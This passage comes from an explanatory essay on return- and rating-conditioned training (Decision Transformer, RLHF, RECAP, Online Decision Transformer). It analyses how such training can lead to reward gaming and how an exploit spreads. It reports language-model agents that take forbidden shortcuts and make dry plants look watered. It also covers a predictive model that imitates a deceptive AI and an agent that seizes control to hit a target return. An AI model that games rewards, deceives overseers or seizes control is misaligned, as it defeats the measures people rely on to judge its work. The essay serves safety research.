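*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an informal account of these results, explains the difference by how quickly more extreme values become rarer. For a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the cases beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five, so a very high total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both value and error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an extreme amount of whichever has the heavier tail.

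Kwa and colleagues studied conditioning mainly to check another result about KL penalties. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces something with an enormous score. The result for conditioning shows that heavy tails also cause trouble without a KL penalty.

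Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked light-tailed. A targeted search for high-scoring texts found none that scored high enough to exploit the KL penalty in this way. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

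The independence assumption is a bigger problem, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that people usually worry about measures that work in ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones. For example, an expert may judge honest proposals well but be helpless against a cleverly manipulative one, and such errors aren't random noise.

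Independence also means that selecting for a high score can't make the average true value lower than it would be without selection. In the robot example, the errors aren't independent of true value. They come entirely from episodes that are worth nothing, so requesting a return of 170 produces episodes worth 5 on average, compared with 100 for plain imitation. This happens even though both groups of returns are normally distributed and so have light tails. Most of the top scores could be gamed even on a bounded scale, such as a rating out of ten.

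### Conditioning compared with training on human feedback

Fine-tuning a language model on a learned measure of human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some AI safety researchers argue that it would be safer to train the model on rating labels and then request a high rating, as with the assistant in the first section.

RLHF makes a model more likely to give any answer that scores well, including a trick that no person ever used. A rating-conditioned model, by contrast, only learns which recorded answers got which ratings, so training on a fixed set of records never rewards it for discovering a new trick.

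A KL penalty narrows that difference, because the ideal result of RLHF is then also a reweighted version of the original model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that conditioning on good feedback also solves a KL-penalized problem, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer gets the requested feedback. This reward can't exceed zero, so an answer with an extremely high score gains nothing over one that is certain to get good feedback. Under ordinary RLHF with a weak penalty, the answer with the extreme score can take nearly all the probability, like the one-in-a-million job in the earlier example.

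The argument also requires data in which people don't game the measure. Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, points out that people's behaviour reflects values that nobody wrote into the reward. If the people in the recordings never knock over a vase, a model that imitates them probably won't either, even if the reward ignores vases. Similarly, if they never game the measure, the model probably won't. But this works only for tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if they perform them badly. Marks thinks this is plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company, and less so for managing a smart power grid.

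Real ratings are unlikely to be this clean, because people flatter customers and hide their mistakes. The robot example shows that one bad episode in a thousand is enough if the request is high. Recordings may also come from AI systems. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models small text-based grid games without telling them the goal or the rewards. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

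In one game, an agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden area, and a supervisor is sometimes absent. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In another game, an agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry plants look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score in that game. The gap between visible reward and hidden score widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward.

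Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the task. In a boat-racing game, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, out of a maximum of about 45. But a policy trained on recordings of such agents would copy the behaviour whatever its cause, and the bad episodes here are far more common than one in a thousand.

Methods other than return-conditioning can also benefit from good data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many standard datasets, offline methods learned safe and effective behaviour even from wrong rewards, such as zero everywhere or the true rewards with the sign reversed. These methods are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, which keeps them close to the data. Return-conditioning has less protection against reversed labels, because a policy that fitted them perfectly would imitate the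 worst episodes in the data when asked for the highest label.

Users must also accept a score that honest people regularly get. At that level, most of the matching answers are ordinary good ones, and conditioning works much like quantilization. But users usually want higher scores, and each increase in the requested score makes conditioning less safe. Developers can make a similar tradeoff in RLHF by strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training early.

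Finally, the model must predict well in situations that differ from the recordings. Marks lists several ways this could fail. A model might imitate people using an internal method whose results resemble human behaviour on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. Gaming and honest work may also differ by only a few actions, so a small prediction error could turn one into the other. Marks notes that image and text generators tend to produce fairly normal output even from nonsense prompts, which is weak evidence against these concerns.

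The main reply to the whole argument is that the highest-scoring policies are the problem, however they are found. If raters' favorite answers are manipulative, RLHF will find them by trial and error, and an extreme request will select them from the records. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, supports this. It reports that models overoptimize flawed measures under RLHF, under methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and when a program picks the best of several answers. This last method involves no training and is close to conditioning on a top score.

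*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a finding that, for the same amount of optimization, reinforcement learning moves a model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence, than picking the best of several answers does. This suggests that conditioning is safer when most scores in the data were earned without gaming the measure and the requested score is moderate, but it gives little reason to trust an extreme request.

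### Language models trained on ratings

Researchers have tried the method on language models since at least the early 2020s. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used it from the start of training. They worked with small models of 124 million parameters and three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. The method has three steps:

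1. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of the training text.
2. A program puts a "good" marker before each one that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. The model learns to predict the text and the markers. To use it, one starts with the "good" marker.

The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Discarding the badly rated text did slightly better on code style but reduced general ability on two of the three tasks. Using the labels throughout training also worked better than adding them near the end. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout and at least 0.0018 with labels added late.

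The same scorers labelled the training text and graded the results, so the experiment could not reveal gaming. If the model had learned to write insults that the toxicity scorer misses, its score would still have improved. Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that led to bad text, and the models trained with markers resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did. But the scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of the search, and the same scorers graded this test too.

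Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, provide a partial check for this kind of gaming. They trained models to suggest replies in customer-service and booking conversations. A reply earned 1 if an automatic measure found it similar enough to what the human agent had said, and 0 otherwise. One method was a Decision Transformer always conditioned on the top reward. The offline methods raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5% and improved two similarity measures that were not part of the reward by about 2% to 3%. A model that had only learned to exploit the reward would probably not have improved these other measures. However, all the measures compare a reply with the same human sentence, so they may share the same flaws.

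Luo and colleagues replaced the numerical label with written comments. A language model, GPT-5-nano, commented on each answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the answer from the question and the comment. Users request an answer by supplying the comment they would like it to receive. The model followed these requests closely. On a set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when the comment was wholly positive and 17.1% when it was wholly negative. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

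Luo and colleagues then had the model answer new questions with positive comments as the request, collected new comments, and trained it on the results. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used numerical scores from the same judge. But the judge gave GRPO's answers higher scores. They conclude that their method avoids gaming the judge.

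This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and the result fits their explanation. If two models are equally accurate and one gets higher marks, the extra marks must come from something other than accuracy, though that could be something worthwhile that the tests did not measure, such as clearer explanations. The method also had trouble when the requested comments praised conciseness. The answers got shorter with each round of training, and the training became unstable.

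Written comments could help a user ask for honest success. In the robot example, a request could specify that the dust came from the room. But this works only if the critic noticed the gaming. If the critic was fooled, the gamed answer is labeled with praise, and conditioning on praise will select it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that models trained on criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

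*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports the largest test so far. A language model rated each training document on five qualities, such as expertise and accuracy, and summarised the ratings as one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with labels on the mathematics and code documents, averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In a related experiment, a model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one when it received no label at test time, so most of the gain comes from supplying one.

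These tests have known answers, or programs that check the code, so the gains can't come from fooling the judge. But a judge's preferences don't always match the task. With written criticism in place of labels, the score rose from 35.7 to 45.9 on one programming test but fell from 49.6 to 47.5 on another. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to criteria designed for general writing instead of code.

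Other labels describe a text's source or content. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting a suitable web address before the prompt can improve results and reduce harmful output. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag into unsafe training text, then steers the model away from continuations likely to produce that tag.

Most of these systems use coarse labels, which probably makes them safer. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", or five grades, a user can't request the one answer in a million that scored highest. Good results with such labels are therefore weak evidence about how the systems would behave when asked for extreme scores.

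### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have raised the requested return step by step and measured how often the policy games its reward. Carey's experiments, described in the previous section, come close, but their policies imitated the top fraction of episodes without using return labels. The usual tests of Decision Transformer report only the stated reward, so they would count gaming as success.

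Marks proposed suitable experiments in 2022. One would train a policy on people playing the tomato-watering game honestly, then check whether it learns to make dry plants look watered. Another would use *Qbert*, an Atari game with a known exploit that gives unlimited points. A third would repeat an earlier study in which a model learned to write summaries that scored highly on a fixed reward model but that people did not like. Each experiment would compare the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a KL-penalized version.

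To test the robot example, researchers would also need to know how many episodes in the training data were gamed. They could mix in gamed episodes at different rates and plot the hidden score against the request. If Bayes' rule describes the trained network well, the hidden score should rise and then collapse, as the average worth did in the first table. A real network might do better, because it can ignore a handful of strange episodes, or worse, because it might apply a trick from one situation to many others. Çağatan and Zhao's text games would be a convenient place to start because they already have separate visible and hidden scores.

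### Impressive results with undesirable causes

Someone can ask a language model trained to predict text for a good result without specifying a rating, by writing a prompt that describes an impressive one. The model then predicts what such a document would contain, which depends on who or what most likely wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would have been outstanding people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer.

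This is harmless in chess, but the paper describes a risk with requests such as a full solution to AI alignment, published a year from now. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to human researchers publishing a real solution by then, and 1 in 1,000 to a deceptive AI publishing a convincing fake. Both are unlikely, but given that one of them happened, the probability that it was the fake is about 91%. The model would then usually output its prediction of what a deceptive AI would write. Requests for things people often produce do not have this problem, because an ordinary author is then the most likely source.

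The model doesn't need examples of such an AI in its training data, since it may infer that one could exist. It also doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it imitates. The paper compares this to a human researcher who tries to act as a malicious superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though their abilities are only human.

A prompt can describe only what a document looks like, just as a return records only what the reward measures. The paper gives an example using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Given a title promising a full solution to AI alignment, the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the prompt also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The added detail changed what the document claimed, but the result doesn't show whether the ideas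 improved.

More detailed prompts can rule out some bad explanations. Including the date, the web address and reviews by several known experts would make a joke or a piece of fiction less likely, but a deceptive AI could fake the reviews. The paper's main suggestion is to ask for the work of people in a world without advanced AI. If the requested result is far beyond what people could do, though, the model may still predict that a hidden AI produced it.

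This worry is more speculative than the robot example, because it assumes that a language model reasons about the causes of a text and acts on the most likely one. The paper offers a small piece of evidence that models do something like this: GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to an AI writer. The paper adds that the model's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI, so the example is inconclusive.

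## Relative requests and repeated retraining

Many of the problems in the earlier sections came from requesting the wrong number. A user can avoid choosing a number by asking for an action that is better than usual in the current situation. Robots given requests of this kind have folded laundry and made coffee. Their makers also retrain the policy repeatedly on its own episodes. This can take the policy beyond what was in the original recordings, but it can also make a rare exploit more common.

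### Better than usual here

The *advantage* of an action a in a state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the average return from taking a in s and then following the behaviour policy, and V(s) is the average return from following the behaviour policy from s onward. An advantage-conditioned policy learns from actions labelled with their advantages, and the user asks it for a high advantage, or just a positive one.

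Averaging reduces the effect of luck. In the betting game, the recorded player averaged −2.17 overall, so the advantage is 3.17 for the safe action, −0.33 for the smaller bet and −2.83 for the larger bet. A policy asked for a positive advantage never bets, whereas a policy asked for a return of 1 bets a third of the time.

This depends on a good estimate of Q. If the label is the return of a single play minus V, a smaller bet that happens to win also gets the label 3.17, and the policy again bets a third of the time.

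A request for a positive advantage also stays within the data. The recorded actions in any state have an average advantage of zero, so unless they are all equally good, at least one is better than average. The robot that was asked for 5,000 points faced an impossible request ten steps before the end, but it could always have chosen a better-than-average action. A request for a particular advantage is less safe. Zhou and Levine (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* that a very high number can fall outside the training data, and that a policy asked for an exact advantage avoids actions better than the one requested.

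A rare and harmful action may be the only one that is better than average. In the sales example, deceptions on one afternoon in a thousand raised average earnings to 0.01 points, so paperwork, which earns 0, was slightly worse than average. A policy asked for a positive advantage would deceive a customer every day. If the label instead marked the best 40% of choices in each situation, most of those would be paperwork, and the policy would deceive a customer on only 0.25% of days.

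An advantage measures how good a move is if the recorded players make the later moves, so it favours the wrong start in the card game. Those players won more often after a heart than after a diamond, so a policy asked for a positive advantage always starts with a heart. It wins half its games, while a policy conditioned on a win wins two thirds. New games could correct the estimate, but only if the policy still sometimes starts with a diamond and then plays well.

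### RECAP, step by step

The best-known use of such labels is RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a model of the same name, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. The method works like this:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
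2. Each step earns −1, a successful ending earns 0 and a failure earns a large penalty. The return of a successful attempt therefore depends on how quickly the robot finished.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction. It gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, and the average of these is V.
4. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action by adding the rewards over the next 50 steps to the value at the end of them, then subtracting the value at the start.
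5. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
6. The robot model learns to predict the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and the label. Training leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the model also learns plain imitation.
7. The robot runs with the label "positive", and the new attempts join the old data for another round.

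Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 600 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 520. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30. The label still depends on luck within those 50 steps, but not on luck later in the attempt.

Amin and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and set the threshold so that about 30% of the actions were positive. When training on a particular task, they usually marked about 40% of the robot's new data as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they marked only about 10%.

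They set one threshold for each task, not for each situation. In a situation where few recorded actions meet the threshold, the label can therefore make those actions much more common, as in the sales example. Small changes can also add up, because the model chooses many actions in each attempt.

Amin and colleagues restart each round of training from the original pre-trained model, which they found useful for preventing drift. They also retrain the value function. Since it predicts the average result over all the data collected so far, the standard for "better than usual" rises as the robot improves.

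### Laundry, coffee and boxes

The robot has two arms, and most of its tasks involve objects that bend, spill or stick together. The last column compares the final model with one trained only on demonstrations of the same task.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | up by about half |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | more than doubled |
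| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414, plus 429 with corrections | more than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | doubled |

The failure rate fell by about half on the varied laundry and the espresso. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On the boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and rose only after the second. In a longer demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

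These gains combine the effects of the labels and of more data. To separate them, Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same T-shirt and shorts data. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other gave more weight to actions with higher advantages. Both completed far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP. The weighting method had a reasonable success rate but was slow.

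RECAP can also remove a specific mistake. In one test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment, so the corrections may have contributed.

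### Guidance

A yes-or-no label gives the user no higher number to request, but a technique called guidance can strengthen its effect. Models like π\*0.6 produce a movement by starting from random numbers and shifting them in small steps, with the network predicting the direction of each shift. With guidance, the network makes this prediction both with and without the label, and the program moves in the direction

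without label + w × (with label − without label).

A weight w of 0 gives plain imitation and 1 gives an ordinary request. Higher weights exaggerate the difference that the label makes.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to choosing actions in proportion to β(a | s) · f(A)^w, where β is the behaviour policy and f(A) is proportional to the chance that an action with advantage A gets the label. The paper proves that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if f never falls as the advantage rises. Suppose the recorded players chose one action 90% of the time and a second action 10% of the time, and the second is three times as likely to get the label. The guided policy chooses the second action 25% of the time at w = 1, 50% at w = 2 and 90% at w = 4. The user can change w without retraining.

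If the advantage alone decides whether an action gets the label, f is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues still found that, with such labels, raising the weight improved performance until the policy broke down. The effect must come from how real networks approximate the label, so the proof cannot show which weight is safe.

Strong guidance can also push movements beyond the data. Suppose the recorded positions of a joint follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positive ones have a mean of 0.5 and the same spread. The guided positions then have a mean of 0.5w. At w = 2 the mean is 1, which is still common in the data, but at w = 10 it is 5, and fewer than one in a million recorded positions are that high.

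Amin and colleagues warn that high weights push actions to the edge of what the model has learned, which can make the robot's movements too aggressive. They rely mainly on the threshold instead and use weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helps. Raising the threshold makes the policy imitate a smaller set of recorded actions, whereas raising the weight can produce actions absent from the recordings.

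With numerical labels, ordinary guidance makes a policy match the requested advantage more closely, even when better actions are available. Zhou and Levine avoid this by taking the difference between the directions for a high label, y₊, and a low one, y₋. During training, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the labels. By Bayes' rule, the log ratio of an action's probabilities under the two policies is then A · (y₊ − y₋)/σ² plus a constant, because the terms in A² cancel. The guided policy therefore tilts towards high advantages with κ = w · (y₊ − y₋)/σ² and is the same kind of penalized maximizer as before.

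This method clearly beat a plain request for a high advantage on six simulated tasks with near-expert data, where high requests often fell outside the data. On 20 tasks with more varied data, the two did about equally well. Here too, performance usually declined when the weight was too large.

### Tests by other groups in 2026

Results from other groups support the basic method but show that the labels and the network's use of them are often poor.

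*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo et al., 2026) reproduced the offline part of RECAP on two real tasks, pouring water and folding a towel. The average success rate was 35% for a model trained only on successful demonstrations, 55% for RECAP with 50 recovery episodes per task and 75% for RECAP with 100. When a person disturbed the robot, the rates were 20%, 30% and 60%. Each condition had only ten trials per task, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. RECAP also had more data than the demonstration-only model.

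A larger test in simulation found a smaller gain. *SimPT* (2026) reports that RECAP raised the success rate from 66.6% to 76.5% over 1,400 trials. The value function had partly memorized its training episodes. In one example, the predicted value rose before the gripper had closed on the object, so the labels credited the wrong movements. Scoring each episode with a value function trained on other episodes, and smoothing the scores over time, raised the success rate to 79.4%.

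Even a correct label helps only if it changes the robot's actions. When Zhou and Levine switched the request between a low and a high advantage on 20 simulated tasks, the usual advantage-conditioned network changed its actions less than half as much as when they changed the random numbers. This is partly because the data usually contain only one action for each situation, so the network rarely sees how the action should change with the label. Zhou and Levine used an imitator to propose several more actions in each situation, scored these with the value function and trained on them too. The policy then responded much more strongly to the request, but it also relied more on the value function's scores for untried actions.

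Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, found a similar weakness in labels written as part of the robot's instructions. They fed the label directly into every layer of the network that produces movements, and trained another network to predict the label instead of calculating it from a value. In 30 trials per task, the success rate rose from 56.7% with the best earlier method to 90.0% for stacking bowls, and from 33.3% to 56.7% for hanging a key.

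Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, tested Evo-RL, another method that alternates between collecting attempts and training offline. With only 20 new attempts per task in each round, and some human corrections, success at folding clothes rose from 75% to 90%. With unfamiliar clothes, it rose only from 65% to 70%. In separate simulations with a different algorithm, they also found that a robot's attempts became more alike as training went on, which leaves less variety for later rounds to learn from.

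### Online Decision Transformer

Return-conditioned policies can learn from their own episodes in much the same way. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, start with an ordinary Decision Transformer and a buffer containing the recorded episodes with the highest returns. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy for a whole episode with a chosen request.
2. Label the episode with the return it actually achieved.
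3. Add it to the buffer and remove the oldest episode.
4. Train the policy on samples from the buffer.

Training also keeps the policy's choices from becoming too predictable, so it keeps trying new actions. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) notes that the original recordings gradually leave the buffer. Once they are gone, the policy imitates only its own past behaviour.

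Relabelling episodes with the return they achieved suits supervised learning, but *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) found that it destabilizes standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, because the policy chose its actions under one requested return and the algorithm evaluates them under another. The paper's method therefore drops the relabelling.

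A similar loop already runs on real robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared a policy and a buffer of recent successful episodes. The policy was trained to imitate these episodes without return labels, with more weight on parts that resembled the moments before a failure. The success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People judged whether each episode had succeeded, so a failure they mistook for a success would have entered the buffer and been imitated.

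### Asking for the 95th percentile

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks proposes starting from human data and repeatedly requesting the 95th percentile of the returns seen so far, so the request rises as the policy improves. Marks considers this a form of quantilizer and also suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human episodes.

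The post's request is for the return at the 95th percentile, but in the discussion below it Marks describes a request for anything in the top 5%. If a new exploit earns an enormous return in one episode in 10,000, a request for the top 5% includes that return, but a request for exactly the 95th percentile does not. Once exploits make up more than 5% of the data, the 95th percentile is itself an exploit's return.

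Marks argued that a harmful new strategy would spread slowly because it would at first be unusual in the data, so people would have time to notice it and give it bad ratings. The writer Gwern disagreed in the comments.

### Would one discovery change everything?

Gwern assumes that a large network trained on episodes learns a model of its environment and can plan with it. A single example, or even a written description, might then teach it that an exploit exists. The discovery would also change the network's estimate of what returns are possible. Gwern imagines returns that seem to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, until one episode earns 10,000. The network should then revise its estimate of the distribution, since the true 95th percentile may be much closer to 10,000. A policy aiming for that percentile would switch to the exploit immediately.

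Marks replied that Online Decision Transformer keeps a buffer of real episodes, from which the program, not the network, calculates the percentile. If the buffer holds 10,000 episodes, the top 5% contains 500, and only one of those uses the exploit. Training would not produce a policy that always used the exploit, because that policy would predict the other 499 episodes very badly.

Marks is right about the method that Zheng and colleagues published, which keeps such a buffer. The 95th percentile of Gwern's distribution is about 125, and one extra episode hardly changes it. If the program draws each request from the 500 best returns, it requests 10,000 only once in 500 episodes.

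Gwern's objection is stronger against other designs. Multi-Game Decision Transformer, for example, draws its requests from the network's own predictions, so a change in those predictions changes the requests. Even requesting a simple average can cause problems. In Gwern's example, the average of the top 5% is about 131, but including the exploit raises it to about 151, which only three or four ordinary episodes in 10,000 would reach. Neither side's argument shows how a real network would generalise from one extreme example.

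### Could an exact target reward seizing control?

Gwern also worried that asking for a moderate return might not prevent extreme behaviour. An ordinary strategy may earn too much or too little. An agent that had seized complete control of its situation would meet the request more reliably, because it could give up any excess to earn exactly the requested return.

Marks again answered that a return-conditioned policy imitates past episodes instead of pursuing the return. If the recorded agents that seized control went on to earn 10,000, their episodes are labeled 10,000, so the policy does not imitate them when asked for 125. If no recorded agent seized control, the policy has no such episode to imitate.

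Repeated training weakens this reply. Suppose ordinary episodes earn exactly the requested return 5% of the time, while the few episodes in which the agent seizes control always earn it. Imitating the successful episodes makes seizing control up to 20 times as common in the next round, and later rounds can make it more common still, in line with Brun and Sun's proof. This still requires some episodes in which the agent seizes control and then stops at the requested return. But such episodes are more likely because the program requests only the remaining points after a policy has taken control.

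### How an exploit spreads

Suppose an exploit appears in one episode in 10,000, and episodes that contain it always rank in the top 5%. If the next policy imitates the top 5%, it uses the exploit up to 20 times as often, which is the quantilizer's limit for one round. If its episodes then replace all the old data, the next round can multiply the rate by 20 again. The table shows how often the policy uses the exploit under this and other arrangements, assuming that imitation is exact, chance plays no part, and the human episodes kept in the data never contain the exploit.

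| Training data and request | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest episodes only, top 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| All episodes kept, top 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 15% | 89% |
| Half human episodes, top 5% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 95% human episodes, top 5% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Newest episodes only, fixed cut-off | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

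Keeping half the data human reduces the growth from twentyfold to tenfold per round, which delays the takeover by only about a round. In general, if a share m of the data is human and the policy imitates the top fraction q, each round multiplies the exploit's frequency by (1 − m)/q. To stop the growth, m must be at least 1 − q. A policy that imitates the top 5% of episodes therefore needs at least 95% human data, while one that imitates the top half needs at least 50%.

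Fixing the cut-off at the original 95th percentile, as in the last row, also stops the exploit's growth. After one round, every episode reaches the cut-off, so imitating the successful episodes no longer favours the exploit. A cut-off reset to the 95th percentile each round always excludes 95% of the data, so it keeps favouring the exploit. A fixed cut-off is less protective when outcomes depend partly on chance. If ordinary episodes reach it only half the time, a rare exploit that always reaches it still nearly doubles in frequency each round.

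Rounds may also be the wrong unit of time, because Online Decision Transformer adds one episode at a time and a newly copied exploit can be copied again almost immediately. With one exploit among the top 500 episodes in a buffer of 10,000, the policy would take about 500 episodes to repeat it. With two, it would take about 250 more, and so on. If the policy adjusted perfectly after every episode, exploits would fill the top 5% after about 3,400 new episodes, long before the whole buffer had been replaced. This is slower than the immediate switch Gwern expected, but on a fast simulator it could leave people very little time to react.

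The calculation leaves out several things that could make the spread slower or faster:

- An exploit that reaches the top 5% only half the time grows half as fast.
- A rare exploit can disappear by chance. At a rate of 0.2%, a round of 300 attempts, as in RECAP's T-shirt training, has about a 55% chance of containing none.
- A network may ignore a single strange episode, or it may apply the trick in situations where nobody recorded it.
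- People may find the exploit and remove it. With 10,000 episodes per round, it would appear about 20 times in the first round and 400 times in the second.

A commenter on Marks's post suggested measuring some of this by adding artificial exploits to the game *NetHack* and seeing how often an agent trained on human games finds and uses them. Another commenter noted that a model trained on its own unselected output should not change on average. Exploits spread because episodes are selected by their returns, and the same selection spreads real improvements. If a better way to fold a shirt first appears in one attempt in 10,000, it spreads at the same rate as an exploit with the same return. Adding human data or imitating a larger fraction of the episodes therefore slows both equally.
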